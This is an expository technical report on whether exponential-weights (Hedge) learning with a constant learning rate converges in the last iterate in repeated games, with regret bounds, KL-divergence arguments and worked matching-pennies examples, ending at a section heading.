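# Last-iterate convergence of exponential weights with constant learning rates in repeated games

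## What is exponential weights, and what would it mean for play to converge?

Exponential weights is a rule for choosing repeatedly from a fixed set of actions. The player keeps a positive weight for each action and, in each round, plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, the player multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have earned in that round. The learning rate $\eta > 0$ controls how strongly a single round shifts the probabilities.

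The rule has several names, among them Hedge and multiplicative weights, because people in different fields reinvented it. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace a close relative to the early 1950s, when game theorists proposed "fictitious play", in which each player plays the best reply to the record of the opponent's past actions. Machine learning researchers arrived at the idea through Nick Littlestone's Winnow algorithm and its successors. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, turned one of these successors, a prediction method by Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, into an algorithm for learning to play repeated games.

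Most of the theory considers a single player and assumes nothing about its environment. When the environment consists of other players running the same rule, each player adapts to the others while they adapt to it, and it is far from obvious that any player's strategy ever stops changing.

### Two small games

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, and assigns each player a payoff for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game in every round. A player may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is strict if each player uses a single action and any player who alone switched to another action would get a lower payoff.

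Most of the discussion will use two games, each with two players and two actions. In matching pennies, each player shows a coin; the row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only equilibrium has both players showing heads with probability 1/2. It is not strict, because when the column player mixes evenly, every strategy of the row player earns zero. The row player's only reason to stay at 1/2 is that the column player could exploit any other probability.

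In the coordination game both players want to do the same thing.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here both-A and both-B are strict equilibria. A third equilibrium has both players mixing evenly, but it is unstable, because if one player leans slightly towards A, the other has a reason to do the same.

In either game, the state of play is the pair of probabilities with which the row and column players use their first actions, so we can picture learning as a path through a square. The interior contains the profiles in which every action has positive probability, and the four corners are the profiles in which neither player randomizes.

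### The update rule

Write $w_i^t(a)$ for the weight that player $i$ gives to action $a$ at round $t$, and $u_i(a, a_{-i}^t)$ for what $a$ would have earned against the actions $a_{-i}^t$ that the others played. In the notation of D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024), in *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, the rule is

$$w_i^{t+1}(a) = w_i^t(a)\,\exp\!\big(\eta_i\, u_i(a, a_{-i}^t)\big), \qquad p_i^t(a) = \frac{w_i^t(a)}{\sum_b w_i^t(b)}.$$

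Each player may have a different learning rate $\eta_i$ and different starting weights. Because the updates multiply, one can unroll them all the way back to the start, and the total weight cancels when one compares two actions:

$$\frac{p_i^t(a)}{p_i^t(b)} = \frac{p_i^0(a)}{p_i^0(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\eta_i \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\big[u_i(a,a_{-i}^k)-u_i(b,a_{-i}^k)\big]\Big).$$

Nearly every argument about the rule starts from this log-ratio formula. The ratio of two actions' probabilities equals its initial value times the exponential of $\eta$ times the difference in their cumulative payoffs. Only payoff differences matter, so adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes nothing. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling $\eta$, so a learning rate is large or small only relative to the payoffs of the game. An action that starts with positive probability always has positive probability,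 though it may shrink towards zero.

In the coordination game, action A earns 1 more than B whenever the opponent plays A and 1 less whenever the opponent plays B. The exponent is therefore $\eta(n_A - n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of times the opponent has played A and B. If a player starts with equal probabilities on A and B, uses $\eta = 0.5$ and has seen twelve more A's than B's, the ratio of A's probability to B's is $e^6 \approx 403$, so the player plays A with probability 0.998.

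Always playing the action that has done best so far can fail badly. Farina (2024), in *Perspectives on learning in games*, gives an example with two actions that pay (0, 1/2) in the first round, then (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. From the second round onwards, the action with the highest total so far always earns nothing, while a coin flip would earn 1/2 per round on average. Exponential weights instead plays the leading action with a probability that grows with its lead, from a slight preference when the lead is small to near-certainty when it is large.

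A variant replaces the exponential factor with a linear one, multiplying each weight by $1 + \eta u$, or by $1 - \eta c$ for an action with cost $c$. For small $\eta$ the two factors are close (1.105 and 1.1 for a payoff of 1 and $\eta = 0.1$), and Arora and colleagues derive very similar performance guarantees for both variants. At $\eta = 1$ the factors are 2.72 and 2, and the difference can matter. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, found games in which the linear variant always settles and the exponential one can cycle for ever, so a theorem about one variant may not hold for the other. This report uses both "exponential weights" and "multiplicative weights" to mean the exponential rule unless it names the linear variant.

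### What the players see

The formula above assumes that each player learns which actions the others drew. This is one of three common assumptions, and whether play converges depends heavily on which one holds.

Under expected-payoff feedback, each player updates against the others' exact mixed strategies, replacing $u_i(a, a_{-i}^t)$ with its average over the actions the opponents might draw. The starting strategies then determine all later ones. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) studies this version. Under sampled-action feedback, each player updates against the actions the others drew and still sees what each of its own actions would have earned. The strategies are now random because they depend on the draws. Under bandit feedback, the player sees only the payoff of the action it played.

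Suppose that in one round of the coordination game with $\eta = 0.5$, the row player uses A with probability 0.6 and the column player uses A with probability 0.7. With expected-payoff feedback, the row player's payoff is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The ratio of A's probability to B's goes from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 1.83$, and the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.647. With sampled-action feedback, if the column player draws A, the ratio becomes $1.5 \times e^{0.5} \approx 2.47$ and the probability 0.712. If the column player draws B, the ratio falls to 0.91 and the probability to 0.476. The average of these two probabilities, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.641, slightly below the 0.647 from expected-payoff feedback. The logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.2 with expected-payoff feedback and by the same amount on average with sampled-action feedback. Bailey, Nagarajan and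 Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, make the same observation about cumulative payoffs, but warn that the two processes can still behave very differently.

In matching pennies, expected-payoff and sampled-action feedback can lead to different play after a single round, even when both players start at the equilibrium. With expected-payoff feedback, heads and tails are worth the same, so neither player ever moves. With sampled-action feedback, each player responds to the action the opponent drew. If the column player draws heads, the row player's heads would have earned 1 and tails −1, so at $\eta = 0.5$ the row player's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

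Which assumption is natural depends on the application. Someone who wants to compute an equilibrium controls all the players and can let them react to exact probabilities. D'Andrea and colleagues instead consider players who may not even know that they are in a game, and who see the actions others took but not the probabilities of those actions. To justify the further assumption that a player learns the payoffs of actions not taken, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, give the example of commuters, who can look up afterwards how long another route would have taken. A bidder in an auction usually can't look up what another bid would have earned, so bandit feedback is the realistic model there.

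Bandit feedback also makes the updates more volatile, because the player has to estimate the payoffs of the actions not played. The standard estimate divides the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action and assigns zero to the others. This is correct on average, but an action with probability 0.05 and a payoff of 1 gets an estimate of 20, and at $\eta = 0.5$ its weight grows by a factor of about 22,000 in one round. Practical versions such as EXP3 mix in some uniform play to keep the probabilities away from zero.

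### What "converge" can mean

The weakest sense of convergence in common use is that the average of a player's strategies over the rounds so far approaches a limit. This can happen even if no single round's strategy is near that limit. If a player alternates between showing heads with probability 1 and with probability 0, the average goes to 1/2, but the player never plays anything like 1/2. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, found similar behavior in gradient descent, a relative of exponential weights, with a fixed step size in two-action zero-sum games such as matching pennies. From any start other than the equilibrium, the path spirals outwards, and after finitely many rounds it stays on the edge of the square of possible strategy pairs. The average still converges to the exact equilibrium.

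Last-iterate convergence concerns the strategies in use at round $t$ as $t$ grows. In its strongest form, there is a single profile such that, for any tolerance, play stays within that tolerance of the profile from some round onwards. This is stronger than having a cluster point, which is a point the sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to. On a bounded set such as the square, every sequence has at least one cluster point, even if it circles forever. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves convergence to a single point for a modified rule with a small constant learning rate, in a class of problems that includes two-player zero-sum games. The hard part of the proof is showing that every cluster point is an equilibrium. A separate argument then shows that the path cannot move away from such a point again.

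A looser form of convergence requires only that play approach a set, usually the set of all Nash equilibria. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) defines last-iterate convergence this way for two-player zero-sum games. It measures closeness by the duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply to the other's current strategy. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In matching pennies, if the players show heads with probabilities $x$ and $y$, it equals $|2x-1| + |2y-1|$. Play that cycles through the four corners, spending equal time at each, has a gap of 2 in every round, although the average strategies have a gap of zero.

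Converging to the set of equilibria is weaker than converging to a single equilibrium, because play could keep drifting within the set forever. The two are equivalent in the coordination game, since its three equilibria are separate points and, once play is very close to one, a single update cannot move it close to another. The distinction matters in games that have whole line segments of equilibria.

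When players sample their actions, the path of strategies is random. The path converges almost surely if, with probability one, it has a limit. Almost sure convergence allows the limit to differ between runs. In the coordination game, for example, play may converge to both-A in one run and to both-B in another.

In an example from D'Andrea and colleagues, play stays in the set of Nash equilibria but never converges to a point. The row player earns 1 whatever happens, so the row player's even mix never changes. The column player earns 1 for choosing left when the row player plays top, or right when the row player plays bottom, and 0 otherwise. By the log-ratio formula, the column player's log-ratio is $\eta$ times the difference between the number of tops and the number of bottoms played so far. This difference is a symmetric random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often and also wanders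 arbitrarily far in both directions. The column player's strategy therefore keeps returning to 1/2 and keeps moving close to certainty on each action. Since the row player mixes evenly, the column player is always indifferent too, so every profile along the way is a Nash equilibrium.

### The question, and why anyone would fix the learning rate

Suppose that every player runs exponential weights with a constant $\eta$. The question is whether the players' current strategies settle and, if so, whether they settle at an equilibrium. The log-ratio formula shows that a payoff difference in round one million moves the log-ratio exactly as far as the same difference did in round one. Since the rule doesn't damp these movements, play can settle only if the payoff differences fade away or favour the same action for so long that its probability approaches 1.

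A learning rate that shrinks over time would add damping, and much of the classical theory uses one. The usual guarantees on regret (the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the payoff actually earned) require either a shrinking rate or a fixed one chosen with the number of rounds known in advance. A player who doesn't know how long the game will last may prefer a constant rate because it needs no schedule. The game may also change. According to *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018), a slowly varying learning rate suits games whose rules keep fluctuating, because it lets players adapt, whereas a rapidly decaying one is better when the game settles down.

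In a continuous-time model, *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) finds that a large constant learning rate gives a better regret bound than a decaying one when players observe payoffs exactly, but might do very badly when the observations are noisy.

D'Andrea and colleagues give the most practical reason to study constant rates, which is that people who tune these algorithms often start with a fixed rate and cut it a finite number of times. The rate is constant after the last cut, so that constant rate is the one that applies to play in the long run.

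## What does the time-average guarantee promise, and what does it leave open?

People trust exponential weights mainly because of a regret bound that holds whatever the other players do. Two classical theorems about averaged play follow from this bound in a few lines. The proof of the bound is short and shows exactly how much a constant learning rate weakens the guarantee.

### The regret bound

Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the player has $n$ actions, each with starting weight 1. Write $u^t(a)$ for what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $W^t$ for the total weight. The regret after $T$ rounds is

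$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u^t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_a p^t(a)\,u^t(a).$$

The second sum is the expected payoff of the strategies in use. If the player draws one action per round, the total payoff over $T$ rounds will differ from this sum by chance, typically by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is negligible per round.

The standard proof, which Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, presents for losses instead of payoffs, bounds the total weight from above and from below. In one round the total weight grows by the factor

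$$\frac{W^{t+1}}{W^t} = \sum_a p^t(a)\,e^{\eta u^t(a)}.$$

This is the average of $e^{\eta X}$, where $X$ is the payoff of an action drawn from $p^t$. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of this average is at most $\eta$ times the average payoff plus $\eta^2/8$. To see where the 8 comes from, treat the logarithm as a function of $\eta$. It starts at zero, its initial slope is the average payoff, and its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which can't exceed 1/4. Half of 1/4 times $\eta^2$ is $\eta^2/8$. Adding up the rounds gives

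$$\ln\frac{W^T}{W^0} \;\le\; \eta\sum_{t}\sum_a p^t(a)u^t(a) + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

For the lower bound, the total weight is at least the weight of the single best action, and $W^0 = n$, so

$$\ln\frac{W^T}{W^0} \;\ge\; \eta \max_a \sum_t u^t(a) - \ln n.$$

Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound:

$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The $\ln n/\eta$ term comes from starting without knowing which action is best, and the $\eta T/8$ term comes from reacting to every round. A larger learning rate shrinks the first term and increases the second. With two actions, $\eta = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, the terms are 6.9 and 125, which together average about 0.013 per round.

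With $\eta = 0.1$, playing longer doesn't help much, because the per-round bound never falls below $\eta/8 = 0.0125$. If the player knows $T$ in advance, choosing $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln n/T}$ minimizes the bound on total regret, which becomes $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln n}$. For 10,000 rounds, this gives $\eta \approx 0.024$ and a bound of about 0.006 per round. For a million rounds, the tuned bound is about 0.0006 per round, while the bound for $\eta = 0.1$ is still about 0.0125.

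A rule is "no-regret" if its regret per round vanishes in the long run against every opponent. Exponential weights with a fixed learning rate is not no-regret. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives a counterexample in which two actions alternate as the better one. For every fixed $\eta$, the weights repeat every two rounds, so the regret grows by the same amount every two rounds.

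We can work out how much. Let the payoffs be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and so on. In the opening round of each pair the weights are equal and the player earns 1/2. The player then leans towards the action that has just paid, at the moment when the other one is about to pay, and earns only $1/(1+e^\eta)$. Each action on its own earns 1 over the pair. At $\eta = 0.1$ the player therefore loses $0.5 - 0.475 = 0.025$ every two rounds, or 0.0125 per round, which matches $\eta/8$ almost exactly. The 8 in the bound is the best possible constant. (Some textbooks settle for less: *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the bound with $\eta T/2$ in place of $\eta T/8$ and leaves a tighter analysis as an exercise.)

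These are worst-case bounds. Two learners playing each other need not produce the worst sequence, and in Bailey and Piliouras's gradient-descent example the averages reach the exact equilibrium even though the step size is fixed. But a player who keeps $\eta$ fixed and wants a guarantee against any opponent has to accept the $\eta/8$ term.

### Averaged strategies in zero-sum games

Let the row player earn $x^\top M y$ when the players use mixed strategies $x$ and $y$, and let the column player lose the same amount. Both run some learning rule for $T$ rounds. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of the strategies they used. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a fixed strategy $x'$ would have earned the row player $T\,x'^\top M\bar y$ in total. The two regrets are therefore

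$$R_{\text{row}} = T\max_{x'} x'^\top M\bar y - \sum_t x_t^\top M y_t, \qquad R_{\text{col}} = \sum_t x_t^\top M y_t - T\min_{y'} \bar x^\top M y'.$$

When we add them, the payoffs that the players actually earned cancel, and

$$\frac{R_{\text{row}} + R_{\text{col}}}{T} = \max_{x'} x'^\top M\bar y - \min_{y'}\bar x^\top M y'.$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the pair $(\bar x, \bar y)$, so if both regrets are small compared with $T$, the averaged strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equality for games on a network, where each player plays a two-player game against every neighbour and all players' payoffs sum to zero.

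The idea goes back to Freund and Schapire, who in 1996 considered a learner whose opponent plays a best reply in every round. Such an opponent never has positive regret, so the learner's regret alone bounds the gap. They used this to give a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem, by which neither player in a zero-sum game loses anything by announcing a mixed strategy first. Later authors usually cite their 1999 paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, whose bounds hold for any number of rounds and any opponent. The method is useful for computing equilibria when the matrix is unknown or too large for linear programming, because the learner needs only the payoffs of its own actions in each round.

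With a fixed rate, the long-run error is at most $\eta/4$, since each player contributes at most $\eta/8$. Payoffs in matching pennies run from −1 to 1, which doubles their range and multiplies the $\eta T/8$ term by four, so each player's regret is at most $\ln 2/\eta + \eta T/2$. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the gap of the averaged strategies is at most about 0.101. This gap equals $|2x-1| + |2y-1|$, where $x$ and $y$ are the players' average probabilities of heads, so the distances of $x$ and $y$ from 1/2 sum to at most about 0.05.

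### Joint play in general games

The cancellation works only because one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, the averaged strategies need not be close to any Nash equilibrium, but if every player's average regret is small, the empirical distribution of their joint play is still an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. Take the joint distribution of actions in each round and average it over all rounds. Under this average, the gain to player $i$ from switching to a fixed action $a'$ is

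$$\frac1T\sum_t \big[u_i(a', p_{-i}^t) - u_i(p^t)\big] \;\le\; \frac{R_i}{T}.$$

The average is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error equal to the largest regret of any player, divided by $T$. Farina notes that in the zero-sum case the error depends on the sum of the regrets instead. If players sample their actions, we can use the frequencies of the profiles they played, and the error grows only by random fluctuations that vanish as $T$ grows. With a fixed learning rate $\eta$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, the long-run error is at most $\eta/8$.

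Here one has to average the joint profiles, not each player's strategy separately. Suppose the players of the coordination game both play A in half the rounds and both play B in the other half. Each earns 1 in every round, and no fixed action would have earned more than 1/2 on average. Averaging their strategies separately gives a profile in which each player mixes evenly and independently, which earns each only 1/2 on average.

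Knowing that play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium often tells us very little. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, observe that the record of play can approach the set of these equilibria without approaching any single one. They also show that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that no sensible player would use. *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024) gives a version of their example with whole-number payoffs. The game is symmetric, so the table lists only the row player's payoffs.

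| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Whatever the opponent does, action 1 pays 1 more than action 2, and action 3 pays 1 more than action 4, so actions 2 and 4 are strictly dominated. Suppose that a coin decides whether both players use action 2 or both use action 4. Each earns 2. A player who commits to action 1 instead earns 3 half of the time and 0 the other half, which averages 1.5, and committing to action 3 gives the same average. Committing to action 2 or action 4 averages 0.5. Neither player gains by committing to a single action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

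Suppose a coordinator assigns each player an action, and each player must decide whether to obey before seeing it. Obeying is worthwhile because the assigned action is correlated with what the other player will do. The timing matters because a player who saw a 2 and could still choose would play 1.

Exponential weights would never behave like this. By the log-ratio formula, the probability of action 2 relative to action 1 shrinks by a factor $e^{-\eta}$ in every round, so at $\eta = 0.5$ it falls by a factor of about 22,000 in twenty rounds. The regret bound does not capture this, because it is the same for every rule with equally low regret, including rules that do far worse. To know where exponential weights goes, one has to study the rule itself.

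### From averages to single rounds

If the strategies converge to a point, their averages converge to the same point. For any tolerance, there is a round after which every strategy is within that tolerance of the limit, and the finitely many earlier rounds have less and less weight in the average as $T$ grows.

If play approaches a set of equilibria without settling on one point, the averaged strategies still approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, because their gap is never larger than the average of the gaps in each round. (The best reply to an opponent's average strategy can't gain more than one gains, on average, by best-replying to each round's strategy.) In other games, the averaged strategies can fail to approach equilibrium. Suppose both players have actions A and B, and both get 0 unless both play B, in which case both get −1. Any profile in which at least one player is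 certain to play A is a Nash equilibrium. Play that kept drifting between (A, B) and (B, A) through (A, A) could therefore stay in equilibrium the whole time, while the separately averaged strategies could have both players using B half the time, which is not an equilibrium.

Convergence of the time average does not imply convergence of play, even in very simple games. In matching pennies, play can cycle through the four corners of the strategy square forever and still average to the equilibrium. In the coordination game, exponential weights has a two-round cycle whose average is the mixed equilibrium. After 10,000 rounds, a single round has a weight of 1/10,000 in the average, so an average of 0.500 for the probability of heads is compatible with any probability in round 10,000, and with a long run of rounds in which the player shows only heads. Wang and colleagues motivate their study by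 noting that a time-average result guarantees nothing about play in any given round.

Researchers use two intermediate notions, both of which measure the duality gap of strategies that the players really used:

- Random-iterate convergence: if we pick one of the first $T$ rounds at random, the expected gap goes to zero as $T$ grows.
- Best-iterate convergence: the smallest gap among the first $T$ rounds goes to zero.

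Last-iterate convergence implies random-iterate convergence, which implies best-iterate convergence. Made-up sequences in matching pennies show that neither implication reverses. Suppose the players are at the equilibrium except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when both show heads for certain. The gap is 2 in those rounds, so the last iterate doesn't converge, but the rounds become so rare that the average gap goes to zero. If instead the players are at equilibrium only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and both show heads in all the others, the best iterate has a gap of zero even though the gap is 2 in nearly every round.

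A random-iterate guarantee is quite strong. If the average gap is 0.01, at most a tenth of the rounds can have a gap above 0.1. In zero-sum games, it also implies convergence of the average, by the inequality above. It amounts to a bound on *dynamic regret*, which compares the player with someone who picks the best action in every round. No rule can guarantee low dynamic regret per round against an arbitrary opponent. The regret bound for exponential weights compares the player only with the best single action, so it doesn't give random-iterate convergence.

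A best-iterate guarantee is much weaker and doesn't imply that the average converges. It is useful to someone who knows the whole game, since they can compute the gap in every round and keep the best pair of strategies. Players who are still learning the payoffs can't easily do this. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* that estimating the gap of a pair of strategies means trying out the best replies to them, which can be very bad strategies to play.

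Cai and colleagues, in the paper on separating the three notions, showed that the rates differ sharply for an "optimistic" variant of exponential weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice. Known rates for the three had been about the same, which suggested that the distinctions might not matter for real algorithms. The results concern bounds that hold with the same constant for every zero-sum game with two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an equilibrium in the interior. The best iterate's gap has such a bound of order $T^{-1/6}$. A bound on the average gap can't shrink faster than about $1/\ln T$, and no such bound on the last iterate's gap goes to zero.

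The bad examples are games in which the equilibrium gives one action a tiny probability $\delta$. The learners spend about $1/\delta$ consecutive rounds with a large gap, starting within a time of order $(1/\delta)\ln(1/\delta)$. By the end of this stretch, the bad rounds make up at least about a $1/\ln(1/\delta)$ fraction of all rounds played so far. The last iterate eventually converges in each of these games, but someone who doesn't know $\delta$ can't say how long to wait.

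### When the average is not good enough

Averaging adds very little computation or memory when solving a small matrix game on a computer. The program keeps a running total of the strategies, with one number per action, and divides by $T$ at the end.

Averaging strategies is harder with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. This is true even without hidden layers. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions through a softmax, so that the difference between two parameters sets the probabilities. If the difference is 4 in one round and 0 in another, the probabilities of the preferred action are 0.98 and 0.5, which average to 0.74. Averaging the parameters instead gives a difference of 2 and a probability of 0.88. To play the true average, one can store every past network and pick one at random for each play of the game, or train another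 network to imitate the average. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, a 2025 paper on games with hidden information, uses imitation. Its algorithm stores sampled situations from all iterations in a buffer, along with the strategies in use at the time, and trains a separate network to fit them.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) encounter the problem with language models in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. A population's preferences between answers can be cyclic, so that no single score per answer reproduces them. One remedy is to treat training as a zero-sum game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer, and to look for an equilibrium of that game. The researchers require last-iterate convergence because deploying an averaged policy would add enormous storage and computation overhead.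 They want the final trained network itself to be close to equilibrium.

Bad strategies from early in training also continue to affect the average, as *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) notes. If a player's probability of choosing an action is off by 0.4 for the first 1,000 rounds and exactly right from then on, the average is still off by 0.04 after 10,000 rounds.

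In other applications the average would be of no use even if it were easy to compute, because the players learn while their strategies are in use. Wang and colleagues apply exponential weights to two banks that compete for mortgage customers by choosing interest rates and credit-score thresholds. A borrower who applies on a given day gets that day's terms, which may be far from equilibrium even if the bank's average terms over the past year were close to one.

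A last-iterate rate should hold in every round, not only at a final round fixed in advance. Otherwise, as Cai and colleagues observe in their paper on turning averages into last iterates, a player could run any no-regret rule for $T-1$ rounds and then play the average of those strategies in round $T$. This would meet the requirement at round $T$ but guarantee nothing about the strategy played in any particular earlier round.

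Good play in every round can also take longer to achieve. Low regret requires a good strategy in most rounds, so a player can occasionally take a bad action to learn its payoff. Last-iterate convergence allows this less and less as play continues. Hait and colleagues credit Fiegel and colleagues with showing that, in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback, the gap of the averaged strategies can shrink like $T^{-1/2}$, while the gap of the last iterate can shrink no faster than $T^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about ten thousand rounds for the average, a million for the last iterate in expectation and a hundred million with high probability.

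## Why does play move away from equilibrium in zero-sum games?

Suppose both players of a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium run exponential weights with expected-payoff feedback. Unless they start at an equilibrium, play moves further from equilibrium in every round, even though the averages from the last section can still do well. The proof is short with the right measure of distance.

### The distance and its one-round change

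The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which comes from information theory. For a player with equilibrium strategy $p^*$ and current strategy $p$ it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p) = \sum_a p^*(a)\,\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two strategies coincide and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as the probability $p$ gives to an action that $p^*$ uses approaches zero. Swapping the two strategies can change its value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads with probability $x$ has divergence $-\tfrac12\ln\big(4x(1-x)\big)$, which is 0.02 at $x=0.6$, 0.51 at 0.9 and 1.61 at 0.99.

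The divergence suits exponential weights because it consists of logarithms of probabilities, and the rule changes those by addition. Write $u(a)$ for what action $a$ earns on average against the opponent's current mixed strategy. Then

$$\ln p^{t+1}(a) = \ln p^t(a) + \eta\,u(a) - \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_b p^t(b)\,e^{\eta u(b)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the growth factor of the total weight, which already appeared in the proof of the regret bound. Averaging over $p^*$ and dividing by $\eta$ gives the player's change in divergence:

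$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{t+1}-\mathrm{KL}_t}{\eta} = \frac{\ln Z}{\eta} - \sum_a p^*(a)u(a) = \underbrace{\sum_a \big(p^t(a)-p^*(a)\big)u(a)}_{\text{first-order term}} + r.$$

The remainder $r$ is the amount by which $\ln Z/\eta$ exceeds the average payoff. For small $\eta$, $r$ is about $\eta/2$ times the variance of $u(a)$ when $a$ is drawn from $p^t$. It is never negative, and $r$ is zero only if all the player's actions earn the same payoff.

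Now add the two players' equations. The row player's first-order term is $x^\top My - x^{*\top}My$ and the column player's is $-x^\top My + x^\top My^*$, so the sum is $x^\top My^* - x^{*\top}My$. At an interior equilibrium every action is in use, so every action must earn the same against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, namely the value $v$ of the game. Both terms therefore equal $v$, and they cancel. With $D$ for the sum of the two divergences, each divided by its player's learning rate, what remains is

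$$D_{t+1}-D_t = r_{\text{row}}+r_{\text{col}} \approx \frac{\eta_{\text{row}}}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{\text{row}}+\frac{\eta_{\text{col}}}{2}\mathrm{Var}_{\text{col}}.$$

The weights $1/\eta$ matter only when the players' learning rates differ. Without them, one player's gain and the other's loss would then be multiplied by different factors and would not cancel.

In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung does this calculation for networks of players and bounds the remainder from above and below when payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and learning rates are at most 1/4. The remainder has the same sign for larger $\eta$ too.

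### Fourteen rounds of matching pennies

The row player starts with probability 0.6 on heads and the column player with 0.5, and both use $\eta=0.5$. In round 0 the column player mixes evenly, so the row player's two actions earn the same and its strategy doesn't change. The column player expects −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails, so its log-ratio falls by $0.5\times0.4=0.2$, which takes its probability of heads to 0.450. The variance of the column player's payoffs is 0.04, so the summed divergence should rise by about $\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\times0.04=0.005$. It rises from 0.0204 to 0.0254.

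The averages in the table run from round 0 up to and including the round shown.

| Round | Row: heads | Column: heads | Divergence | Average, row | Average, column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.025 | 0.600 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.039 | 0.576 | 0.429 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.048 | 0.553 | 0.414 |
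| 6 | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.073 | 0.497 | 0.409 |
| 8 | 0.301 | 0.610 | 0.111 | 0.453 | 0.443 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.759 | 0.162 | 0.443 | 0.495 |
| 12 | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.235 | 0.473 | 0.536 |
| 14 | 0.845 | 0.530 | 0.325 | 0.519 | 0.545 |

By round 14, play has circled the equilibrium once and returned to the side where it began, but the row player now shows heads with probability 0.845. The divergence is sixteen times its starting value. The two players' average probabilities of heads are 0.519 and 0.545.

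The log-ratio formula shows how play can move away from equilibrium while the average strategies converge to it. In matching pennies, the column player's average probability of heads over $T$ rounds differs from 1/2 by exactly the change in the row player's log-ratio divided by $4\eta T$. The average therefore converges to 1/2 even if the log-ratio grows forever, as long as it grows more slowly than $T$.

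Bailey and Piliouras worked out how fast play moves away from equilibrium under gradient descent when each player has two actions. Each turn around the equilibrium adds a roughly constant amount to the distance from it, measured in cumulative payoffs, and takes a number of rounds proportional to that distance. So $T$ rounds contain about $\sqrt T$ turns, the distance grows like $\sqrt T$, and the error of the average strategies shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Exponential weights in matching pennies probably follows the same pattern, because a player who puts almost all probability on one action has almost no payoff variance. The outward push then comes in short bursts, when a player is switching from one action to the other.

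### Without steps, the distance stays constant

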